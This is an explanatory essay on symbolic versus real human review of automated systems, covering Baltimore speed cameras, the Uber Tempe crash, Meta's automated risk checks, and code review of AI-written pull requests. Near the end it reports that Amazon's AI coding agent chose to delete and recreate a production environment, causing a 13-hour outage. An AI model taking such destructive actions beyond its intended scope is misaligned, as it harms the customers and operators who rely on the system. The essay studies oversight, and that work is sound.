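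If the photos are half a second apart, a car going 38 miles per hour moves about 28 feet between them, and one going 25 moves about 18. An officer can't reliably judge that difference by eye. The city eventually considered painting lines on the road near the cameras so that reviewers could. Doty's ticket suggests that someone hadn't looked properly, but for many of the other tickets, an officer could have studied the photos for a minute and still approved a false reading.

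Xerox received $19.20 of each $40 fine, according to Ritchie's *O'Malley Says Law Bans Speed Camera Bounties*. If the driver paid, it earned as much from a wrong ticket as from a correct one, and it earned nothing from a ticket its staff rejected. State law prohibited such fees for contractors that operate speed cameras, but Baltimore argued that the city operated its cameras. A judge rejected the same argument from neighboring Baltimore County about its own contract with Xerox, according to Overlawyered's *Baltimore judge* (2013).

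Baltimore kept the other $20.80 from each paid ticket. It issued about 700,000 speed camera tickets in the 2012 fiscal year, so its share would have been about $14.6 million if every driver had paid. Reviewing each ticket for two minutes would have taken about 23,300 hours, or a year's work for 13 full-time officers. At an assumed $60 an hour, this would have cost $1.4 million, less than a tenth of the city's share. The city might not have had 13 officers to spare, but the program could have paid for better review.

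The officer's signature was also weaker evidence of review than it seemed. *Dead Man Writing* (2011), a post on the blog Simple Justice, cites a local television report that about 2,000 tickets went out with Officer James Fowler's signature after he died in a car accident. The tickets came from the city's red light cameras, which used a similar sworn statement. Police blamed a computer glitch at the camera company, denied approving tickets in bulk, and said that their internal copies named the officer who had reviewed each one. That may well be true, but a glitch can put the wrong signature on 2,000 sworn statements only if software adds the signatures, and a driver then cannot tell whether an officer reviewed the ticket.

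### How many tickets were wrong

The estimates differed enormously.

| Who made the estimate | What it covered | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| City officials, 2012 | All 83 speed cameras | Under 0.25% |
| Xerox, December 2012 | Five cameras that it took offline | 5.2% |
| Xerox, December 2012 | The remaining cameras | Under 0.5% |
| The city's auditor, URS | Nearly 1,000 tickets from 37 cameras on one day in 2012 | Over 10%, with another 26% questionable |

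City officials received the URS findings in April 2013 and did not publish them. Broadwater and Calvert (2014) obtained the data nine months later and reported it in *Secret audit found city speed cameras had high error rates*. URS could vouch for only about 64% of the tickets. Twelve cameras had no errors, while one on Loch Raven Boulevard had an error rate of 58%. If 10% of the year's 700,000 tickets were wrong, drivers received 70,000 false tickets, with fines totaling $2.8 million.

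The Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014) called the audit "inconclusive" and denied that the city had tried to hide information from the public. The audit covered a single day at fewer than half of the cameras, which is a weak basis for a citywide estimate. But even if the true error rate was only 2%, the city had understated it by a factor of eight.

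These figures don't show how many errors the officers caught, because nobody published the number of tickets they rejected. An officer who stopped nine out of ten bad tickets could still have passed thousands of them, but the daily volumes make such a high catch rate hard to believe.

### The shutdown and the new program

Xerox's contract ran out at the end of 2012, shortly after the *Sun* published its investigation. The new contractor, Brekford, was to receive $11.20 per ticket, according to WJZ's *City To Pay New Speed Camera Vendor Per Citation*. Brekford had trouble from the start, and its cameras also produced inaccurate speed readings. The city turned the cameras off in April 2013 and said it did so within a week of reviewing the URS findings. That December it paid Brekford $600,000 to end the contract, the radio station WYPR reported. The shutdown cost the city $14 million in expected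 fines that year.

A city council investigation in 2015 mainly blamed a shortage of staff, at both the city and its contractor, for the volume of tickets. It also found that the city had come to depend on the fines. Such dependence can give a city a reason not to review tickets closely, even when it also lacks the staff to do so. Soon after Brekford took over, city managers pressed it to start producing tickets, and the company heard that idle cameras were costing Baltimore $1 million a month, according to *Baltimore, Maryland Looks To Revive Traffic Cameras*, also on TheNewspaper.com.

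In 2014 Maryland banned per-ticket pay for speed-camera contractors and required an ombudsman to hear drivers' complaints. Baltimore restarted its speed cameras in 2017 under a $5.4 million, five-year contract. Contractor staff would review each ticket first, then the transportation department, and finally a police officer, according to Police Magazine's *Baltimore Speed Cameras Return Under Stricter Laws* (2017). The official in charge gave the review process as a reason for drivers to trust the cameras.

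In Baltimore, 962 people received duplicate speed camera tickets on the first day of ticketing. The contractor had added a manual review as an extra check, and someone then submitted the file twice, according to Associated Press' *New speed camera vendor issues $39K in duplicate tickets in Baltimore* (2017).

The new reviewers rejected thousands of tickets, so they were clearly doing more than signing. According to the Baltimore City Department of Audits' *Performance Audit of Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System* (2018), the transportation department counted 24,237 errors among 810,606 potential violations in the first ten months, or about 3%. Reviewers caught all but 11 of them, and the ombudsman found the rest. The auditors doubted these numbers because the department had first told them that it kept no such records. They also found a case in which one officer had done both the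 second and third reviews, though the rules required different people.

Baltimore reported no errors among the 577,069 speed camera tickets it issued in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Maryland Police Training and Standards Commission's *Speed Monitoring Systems Annual Report FY 2025* (2025). If reviewers had let through only one error in every 10,000 tickets, there would have been about 58, so the zero probably reflects how the city counts errors. Charles County, which issued about a twentieth as many tickets, reported 1,095 errors.

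### Does promising a reviewer increase acceptance?

Baltimore's experience can't show whether the officer's signature made drivers more willing to accept their tickets, since every ticket had one. Experiments can test for such an effect by comparing people who have a human in the process with people who don't.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) recruited 292 people in Zurich, just over half of them students at the technical university ETH. Each participant predicted how 20 American high school students had ranked on a national math test, using nine facts about each student, such as their favorite subject and their family's economic status. More accurate predictions could earn a bonus of up to 15 Swiss francs. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

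Before every fifth student, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles for the same student. For 108 participants, the estimate automatically became their answer, while the other 184 could change it before submitting.

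Participants who couldn't change the estimate chose the model 66% of the time, while those who could chose it about 73% of the time, so having some control made people more willing to use an algorithm. The comparison is imperfect because the group with control knew they would get the source they had asked for only 60% of the time. That group also felt more confident in their answers.

Participants who could change the estimates made slightly worse predictions, off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for those who had to accept them. They changed 63% of the estimates, so they weren't rubber-stamping. But they changed the least accurate estimates less often than the others (60% compared with 64%) and by smaller amounts.

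The participants may have been less careless than they seem, because they had the same nine facts as the model. Both would have underestimated a student who did much better than those facts suggested. A reviewer with other information, such as an interview with the student, might have predicted more accurately.

The experiment shows that people prefer an algorithm they can overrule themselves. It doesn't show that people subject to an algorithm's decision, such as a driver with a ticket from Baltimore, would be more willing to accept it because an official could overrule it.

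Other experiments come closer to that situation, but their results conflict. In *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked people to rate the legitimacy of hypothetical government decisions. Adding human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate even when the system was likely to make significant errors, which is the result an organization with a weak system and a symbolic reviewer would hope for. The effect was greatest for important decisions such as parole.

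*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) found no evidence that human oversight made a loan decision seem fairer to its 267 participants. Being able to contest the decision did make the process seem fairer, and explanations helped people feel properly informed. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cautions, based on earlier research, that the mere presence of human oversight may not be enough and that people also need meaningful ways to challenge a decision.

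Studies comparing human and AI decisions also have mixed results. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 paper on how junior high school students accept decisions, cites research in which people rated AI decisions as less fair and harder to understand, and other research that found the opposite. In one study it describes, undergraduates couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an AI had graded their essays, but lost confidence in the grades once they learned it was an AI. If a label alone can change how people feel about a grade, an organization may benefit from attaching a human name to an automated decision.

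Participants in these experiments generally have to imagine what the reviewer does. In a test closer to the Baltimore case, researchers would tell one group that an officer had approved their ticket and another that the officer had spent nine seconds on it. If acceptance were lower in the second group, that would suggest that promising human review raises acceptance partly because people assume a more careful review than they get.

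### Apparent and actual involvement

Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, ask whether it matters if a human only appears to be involved. They separate how a system appears from how it works, which gives four combinations. Appearance matches reality for a judge who hears and decides a case, and for a vending machine that runs automatically. The two differ for systems that only seem to involve human judgment, and for "automated" services that secretly depend on workers.

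They argue that when a system doesn't work the way it appears to, people make worse choices about it and the public has a harder time governing it. Baltimore illustrates both problems. A driver who believes that an officer has checked the speed may pay $40 instead of requesting a trial. A council member who believes the same may see less need for an independent audit. With a fully automated ticket, both would at least have known that they were relying on the radar.

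A lawyer who approves a lawsuit in four seconds is involved, because he can stop it, but not in the way his signature implies. It may be more useful to ask which errors the reviewer could have caught than whether a person was involved, and to compare the answer with what the organization leads people to believe.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when most of the evidence suggests they can't. Such policies can then legitimize flawed systems. Officials who might have rejected a system adopt it because a person will check the output, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

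Green proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human reviewers could do what it expects of them. The public could then examine that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Under this proposal, Baltimore would have had to test its officers before mailing any tickets. Mixing false speed readings with real ones would probably have shown that the officers missed most radar errors, and the city would have learned in 2009 that it needed lines on the road.

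The argument has limits. The later Baltimore figures and the Medicare reviews in Texas suggest that some reviewers do change outcomes, so an agency might well be able to meet Green's standard. The proposal also depends on officials and voters examining the evidence critically, and a technical report can give people empty reassurance, just as a signature can.

Legitimizing an imperfect system isn't always bad, either. The Maryland Office of Program Evaluation and Government Accountability's *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) found that violations at nine speed cameras fell by a combined 42% between the first month of operation and the same month a year later. The evaluation had no comparison sites, but if cameras do slow drivers near schools, losing them over a few bad tickets would also do harm.

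### Someone to answer for the decision

Defenders of human review can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. Crootof and colleagues list taking responsibility as one of the roles a human might have. When an officer is named, a driver can question that officer in court and a judge can hold the officer to an oath, even if the officer barely looked at the photos.

The foreclosure cases support this better than Baltimore does. Jeffrey Stephan barely reviewed his affidavits, but because he had sworn to them, a homeowner's lawyer could question him under oath, and his answers helped expose the practice. If GMAC's software had filed the documents without anyone's signature, it might have taken much longer to learn how the company prepared them.

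In Baltimore, though, drivers couldn't always identify the person who was supposed to be accountable. The 2,000 red light tickets carried the name of an officer who was dead. Calvert couldn't tell from the signature on Doty's ticket which officer had approved it, and the police spokesman didn't name the officer when asked.

Drivers in Baltimore can now ask the ombudsman to look at a ticket or request a court hearing, according to the City of Baltimore's *Automated Traffic Violation Enforcement System (ATVES)* page. A city could also offer both without a symbolic reviewer, and state on the ticket that no person had checked it. That would be more honest, and if Yurrita and colleagues are right, people might find it just as fair.

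However, appeals help only people who file them. A driver who does nothing by the due date automatically admits liability, and one who loses in court may have to pay costs on top of a $40 fine. In the new program's first ten months, the ombudsman made 11 corrections while the reviewers made more than 24,000, which suggests that an appeal process would miss many errors if nobody checked the tickets first.

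### Facial recognition and the promise of a human check

Police departments that use facial recognition commonly promise that a person will check any match before officers act on it. Their policies often describe a match as an investigative lead that needs other evidence to support an arrest.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a store. Facial recognition software had matched his driver's license photo to a blurry image from the store's security video. *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Kashmir Hill, 2020) reports that the document detectives received stated in capital letters that the match was only a lead, not probable cause for arrest. Detectives then showed a set of photos to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person, and she picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and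 prosecutors later dropped the case.

This process formally included a human check, but the check was hardly independent of the software, which had searched a large collection of photos for someone who looked like the thief. If the thief's own photo isn't in the collection, the search may return an innocent person with a similar face. A reviewer who is then asked whether the two faces look alike will often confirm the mistake, however carefully they look. An alibi or a phone's location would be a much better test, because the software didn't use either to select the suspect.

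In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based solely on facial recognition results, or on a photo lineup that directly follows a facial recognition search. Police had arrested Williams after such a lineup.

Police have arrested others the way they arrested Williams. MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) reviewed records from 23 police departments for the *Washington Post* investigation *Arrested by AI* and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases contrary to the department's own policy. This is policy–practice decoupling, and vague rules can't explain it. But the reporters could examine only departments with detailed records, and arrests don't show how many false matches other officers rejected.

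Even an officer who follows the policy may not be good at comparing faces. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study of nearly 4,000 people that found wide differences in ability. The algorithms agreed most with the people who scored highest on a face recognition test. David Dobolyi, the study's lead author, said that an average person may do no better than a particular model, and that organizations should measure how good their reviewers are. Participants compared faces in a test, not in police investigations, but a department that promises a human check without testing its reviewers still doesn't know how reliable that check is.

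### Acceptance as an effect and as a purpose

Even if a promise of human review makes people more accepting, officials may have made it for other reasons. Baltimore needed officers' signatures because state law required them, whether or not drivers cared. Police may describe a facial recognition match as a lead simply because courts expect more evidence. In both cases, officials may also have believed that the check worked.

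Timing is slightly better evidence. In December 2012, days after the *Sun* reported Doty's ticket, Baltimore's transportation director announced plans for another layer of review. That looks like an attempt to calm the public, but an official who had just learned that the existing reviews were failing might have done the same. The director also acknowledged that reviewing several tickets a minute didn't make sense, and planned to discuss the officers' workload with the police commissioner.

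An organization that kept advertising a review after learning that it didn't work would be stronger evidence. Baltimore only partly fits that description. The city withheld the URS findings, and its lawyer argued that releasing them would violate a settlement with Xerox and expose the city to legal risk. But the city also stopped issuing tickets, which an official concerned only with the program's image and income would have been reluctant to do.

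The council's investigation did find direct evidence of a concern with appearances, but it involved a different assurance. Brekford was paying a traffic safety researcher who also advised on the program, and the city agreed to hire him separately. Brekford's chief executive called this "great news" in an email to the researcher and said the city would do it "so it looks independent." The council's report allowed that there may have been nothing improper about the arrangement. The published accounts of the city's investigations describe no such message about the officers' signatures, but police refused to be interviewed by the inspector general, so there may be more to learn about what they thought the signatures were for.

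## The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to catch the software's mistakes while the car was moving, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and camera footage. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found serious failures by both Vasquez and Uber.

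### The last six seconds

The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching several times. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path.

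The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that it could confirm the hazard or the driver could take over, but the software gave the driver no warning during that second. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme maneuvers. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. With 0.2 seconds left, it was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

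The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system, but Uber turned it off whenever its own software was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her path and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo fixed both problems within nine months of the crash.

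Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. One of these looks lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 mph to travel a third of a mile. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she had not.

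According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez could also see the road, knew how to brake and didn't need anyone's permission, so her job was not symbolic in the way that signing Cigna's denials was.

### What Uber had changed

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to record unusual events. After installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, who then had to look away from the road occasionally to do what Uber asked. The change also removed a colleague who would probably have objected to the television show.

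Uber told investigators that using one person per car allowed it to run more test cars. That is a documented reason for the decision, but it doesn't show that managers knowingly accepted more danger. The new tablet gave them a plausible reason to think one person could manage. They also had reason to doubt it, since Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two safety drivers.

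Uber could have used the cameras inside its cars to check on drivers, but managers rarely watched the videos unless someone had reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 drivers who had broken the ban on phones. They fired nine and retrained the other nine, although Uber's rules called for firing anyone who used a phone while operating a car. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never been in trouble with Uber, and had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

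Supervisors could have done more checking without spending much time on it. If a supervisor had looked at ten random moments of video from the fatal trip, Vasquez would on average have been looking down in three or four. One could have been a glance at the tablet, but several would have been a good reason to watch more. Uber had 254 safety drivers and 16 supervisors in Tempe. Even if every driver had worked on the same day, checking each for two minutes would have taken about half an hour per supervisor. Nobody has established whether Vasquez watched shows on earlier trips, so these checks might not have caught her in time, but drivers who expected them would have had more reason to put their phones away.

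Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also in charge of safety. The same person was therefore responsible for keeping the test cars running and for judging whether they were running safely.

Supervision mattered because people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer, according to research cited by the NTSB. Uber later acknowledged underestimating how difficult the driver's job would be, Streetsblog USA reported.

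The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture." It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The evidence for these causes is much stronger than the evidence for why Uber's managers made their choices.

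### Who faced the consequences

Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

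Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family. It also stopped testing on public roads for nine months, lost its permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation. But Vasquez was the only person who faced a criminal charge.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses this as a metaphor for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator," and this can happen without anyone planning it.

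One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the pipes. Early news coverage still focused on human error.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not tell that it had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more likely to form right after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has had time to investigate the system.

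In the first days after the Tempe crash, television stations and websites repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, and the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. Investigators had not yet published their findings about the delayed braking or the missing second operator. An immigration officer who accepts a tool's bad recommendation can often blame the tool, but Vasquez did not have that protection.

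Still, the concept of a moral crumple zone fits only part of the case. Elish is concerned with people blamed for things they couldn't control, and Vasquez could have put down her phone and watched the road. If she had instead missed Herzberg because she looked at the tablet for four seconds to record a stopped school bus, as Uber asked drivers to do, charging only her would have been a much clearer example. It was fair to blame Vasquez, but her fault doesn't excuse Uber for removing other protections.

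| Protection | What happened to it | Evidence that it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver | Vasquez was watching a show | She would probably have had time to respond |
| A second operator | Uber dropped the role about five months earlier | Plausible, but nobody tested it |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Uber turned it off | It avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations |
| Better detection and braking by Uber's software | Uber added them after the crash | In Uber's simulation, the car braked in time |
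| Regular checks of driver videos | Managers rarely did them | They could have revealed phone use on earlier trips |

### How blaming a driver affects the company

Blaming the driver can reduce the share of the harm that a company bears. In an invented example, a company can spend $100,000 a year on cameras that sound an alarm when a driver looks away. The cameras reduce the chance of a fatal crash from 5% to 3% a year. Such a crash does $12 million of harm, so the cameras prevent an average of $240,000 of harm a year. If courts hold drivers responsible for two-thirds of the harm, the cameras save the company only $80,000 a year, less than they cost.

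Uber's incentive was probably stronger than that, because American employers are generally liable for harm their employees negligently cause at work. In a civil suit, Uber would have gained little by saying that its own driver was careless. Vasquez's criminal sentence, however, was probation that she served herself, and it gave Uber no direct financial reason to supervise the next driver better.

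Uber improved supervision after the crash. It went back to two people per car and installed cameras that sound a chime and alert a supervisor when a driver looks away for several seconds. It also created an independent safety department and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. Prosecutors had not charged the company or Vasquez by the time testing resumed in December 2018, so the suspension, the settlement, the publicity and the federal investigation are more likely than criminal charges to have prompted these changes. The evidence can't show how much each one mattered.

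The incentive can be weaker when the driver is a customer, because blaming the driver can reduce what the manufacturer owes. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, and his car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

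In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash, according to Claims Journal (2026). Tesla argued that it shouldn't be held responsible for a distracted driver, but the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout helped make the inattention possible (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. McGee had settled with the victims separately.

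Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. That share alone would have covered a third of the harm, as in the invented example. But the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to nearly twice the full loss. If Tesla faced a similar verdict in just over half of comparable crashes and paid nothing in the others, it would pay for the full harm on average.

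Tesla doesn't lose every case. In 2023 a California jury sided with the company in the first trial over a death blamed on Autopilot (Fortune, 2023). Tesla has settled other cases, including one described in Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

The Florida award could still shrink. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked an appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Under that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million, which is still more than the full loss. Without punitive damages, it would pay a third of the loss.

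### Rules about the person in the car

Regulators can require better supervision without waiting for a lawsuit, but a rule based only on whether a person is present may do little. Less than three weeks before the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement that they met certain safety and legal requirements. Companies that kept a person in the car didn't have to submit one, so Uber never did. Arizona had no process for verifying the statements, so filing one might not have made much difference.

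Pennsylvania published more demanding guidance after the crash. To get a permit, a company had to explain how it would deal with tired or inattentive drivers. To test at speeds above 25 mph, it needed either a second person in the front of the car or extra training for a driver working alone. The permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and the state asked each of them for more information before approving its application.

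When the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, every company testing in Pennsylvania had two people in each car. In Arizona, other companies could still test with one person in each car, as Uber had on the night of the crash.

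## Human approval of products and code at Meta and Amazon

In 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began removing people from most of its safety checks, partly to release new features faster. Uber had similarly removed the second operator from its test cars so that it could run more of them.

Meta's risk assessors used to have to approve each new feature or update before the company could release it to billions of users. They assessed whether the change might violate people's privacy, harm children or spread false information. Internal documents obtained by Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, show that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

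Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks or where the team wants more feedback, but the team decides whether to ask for human review.

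Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human experts for "novel and complex issues." The documents show that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both could be true, since many changes in these areas are trivial. But the team that wants to launch a change now usually judges whether it is trivial.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks." Even a conscientious team may not realize that a feature could reveal a user's location to strangers. The team would then leave this risk out of the questionnaire, and the AI may have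 no other way to detect it.

Meta has been under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission since 2012, which made its privacy reviews mandatory, according to current and former employees. If the agreement requires a review without setting how much of it a person must do, Meta could automate most of the work and still comply. The plan might affect Europeans less, because Meta's Irish headquarters will keep control of decisions about products and data in the EU.

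Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, wrote that the change would "simplify decision-making." Meta also said that it audits the automated decisions and has spent over $8 billion on its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*.

The best argument for the plan is that it could give reviewers more time for difficult cases. Suppose 20 reviewers assess 1,000 projects a month and have about three hours for each. If software handles 900 of the projects, they can spend about 32 hours on each of the remaining 100. But this works only if Meta keeps the reviewers and the product teams send them the right projects. Audits could test whether the teams do so, if the auditors look at the product itself and don't just reread the questionnaire.

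### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

While Meta was removing reviewers, Amazon was adding some. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a tool that shows customers their costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment," which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*

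In a correction published in February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error," specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It said the interruption affected a single service in one of its 39 regions. Still, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counted as a peer. The review's effectiveness also depends on what the peer approves. A colleague who saw the planned deletion could have stopped it in seconds, but one who approved only the engineer's access might never have known what the agent was about to do.

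In March, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* cites reports that Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in the first and 6.3 million in another. The *Financial Times* then reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had said in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a document for the meeting on the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that someone deleted this before it took place.

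*2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's second published correction to March 11. The table compares that correction with the reports.

| Question | Reports citing internal documents | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the outages? | AI-assisted changes were one factor in a series of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
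| Must senior engineers approve juniors' AI-assisted changes? | Yes | No |
| Did Amazon add approvals? | Yes, for about 335 critical systems over 90 days | It added none specifically for engineers working with AI tools |

Amazon said that in the one incident involving AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and that the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

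The last row of the table isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the 90-day "code safety reset" could require extra approval for any change to a critical system, whether a person or AI wrote it. The sign-off rule is harder to reconcile with the company's denial. Treadwell may have proposed it and Amazon then dropped it, or the note may have described something narrower. TechRadar's *Amazon is making even senior engineers get code signed off* went further than the reported note, which covered only junior and mid-level engineers. It isn't safe to assume the rule ever took effect.

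### More responsibility or more time?

Reports about the reset mention additional approvals, documentation and automated checks, but not lower output targets or extra time for the people giving the approvals. Amazon had cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January. The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers, and it isn't clear how many of the people who left had reviewed code.

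A sign-off rule could take up a senior engineer's whole day. If a senior engineer supervised five juniors who each submitted four AI-assisted changes a day, spending half an hour on each change would take ten hours. The senior engineer would have to give up all other work or approve changes faster, and would be named as the approver if one of them caused an outage. Unless reviewers had more time, the rule would mostly shift blame to them, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

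The reset may have indirectly given reviewers some time. Treadwell wrote in internal documents quoted by NDTV that it would introduce "controlled friction." If the extra paperwork halved the number of changes engineers submitted, reviewers could spend twice as long on each one.

### How people review AI-written code

The best public evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share and develop software. A programmer who wants to change a project's code usually submits a "pull request," which other people can examine before someone merges it. AI agents now submit them too. OpenAI's Codex alone opened more than 400,000 in the two months after its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

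*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. AI agents wrote most of the review comments. People wrote about 11,100, of which 65% evaluated the change or dealt with the review process and 28% gave instructions to an agent. People therefore left roughly one evaluation or process comment for every five pull requests. Some people may have read the code without commenting, so the actual amount of checking was probably higher.

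*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that projects accepted 83.8% of agent-written pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. Projects turned down the agents' work almost twice as often, though they may have had reasons other than bad code. Review times were similar, and projects merged most pull requests of both kinds without revision.

When people review AI-written code, it may take more back-and-forth. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is consistent with the finding that most agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, because projects could skip many of them and still spend longer on the ones they discussed.

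The results also depend on which agents and projects researchers include. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that many of these studies use the same dataset, AIDev, yet reach opposite conclusions about the size of AI-written changes, how often projects accept them and how much effort they take to review. Open-source projects often rely on volunteers, so their habits may differ from Amazon's.

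Acceptance rates don't show whether the code was good. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) looked at build code, the instructions that turn source code into a working program. Projects merged a large share of the AI-written changes with few edits. Some changes contained security problems, such as passwords written directly into the code, while many others removed existing problems. Projects might reasonably skip review when a change is obviously sound, but studies cited by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that code quality didn't explain which agent-written changes went through without comments.

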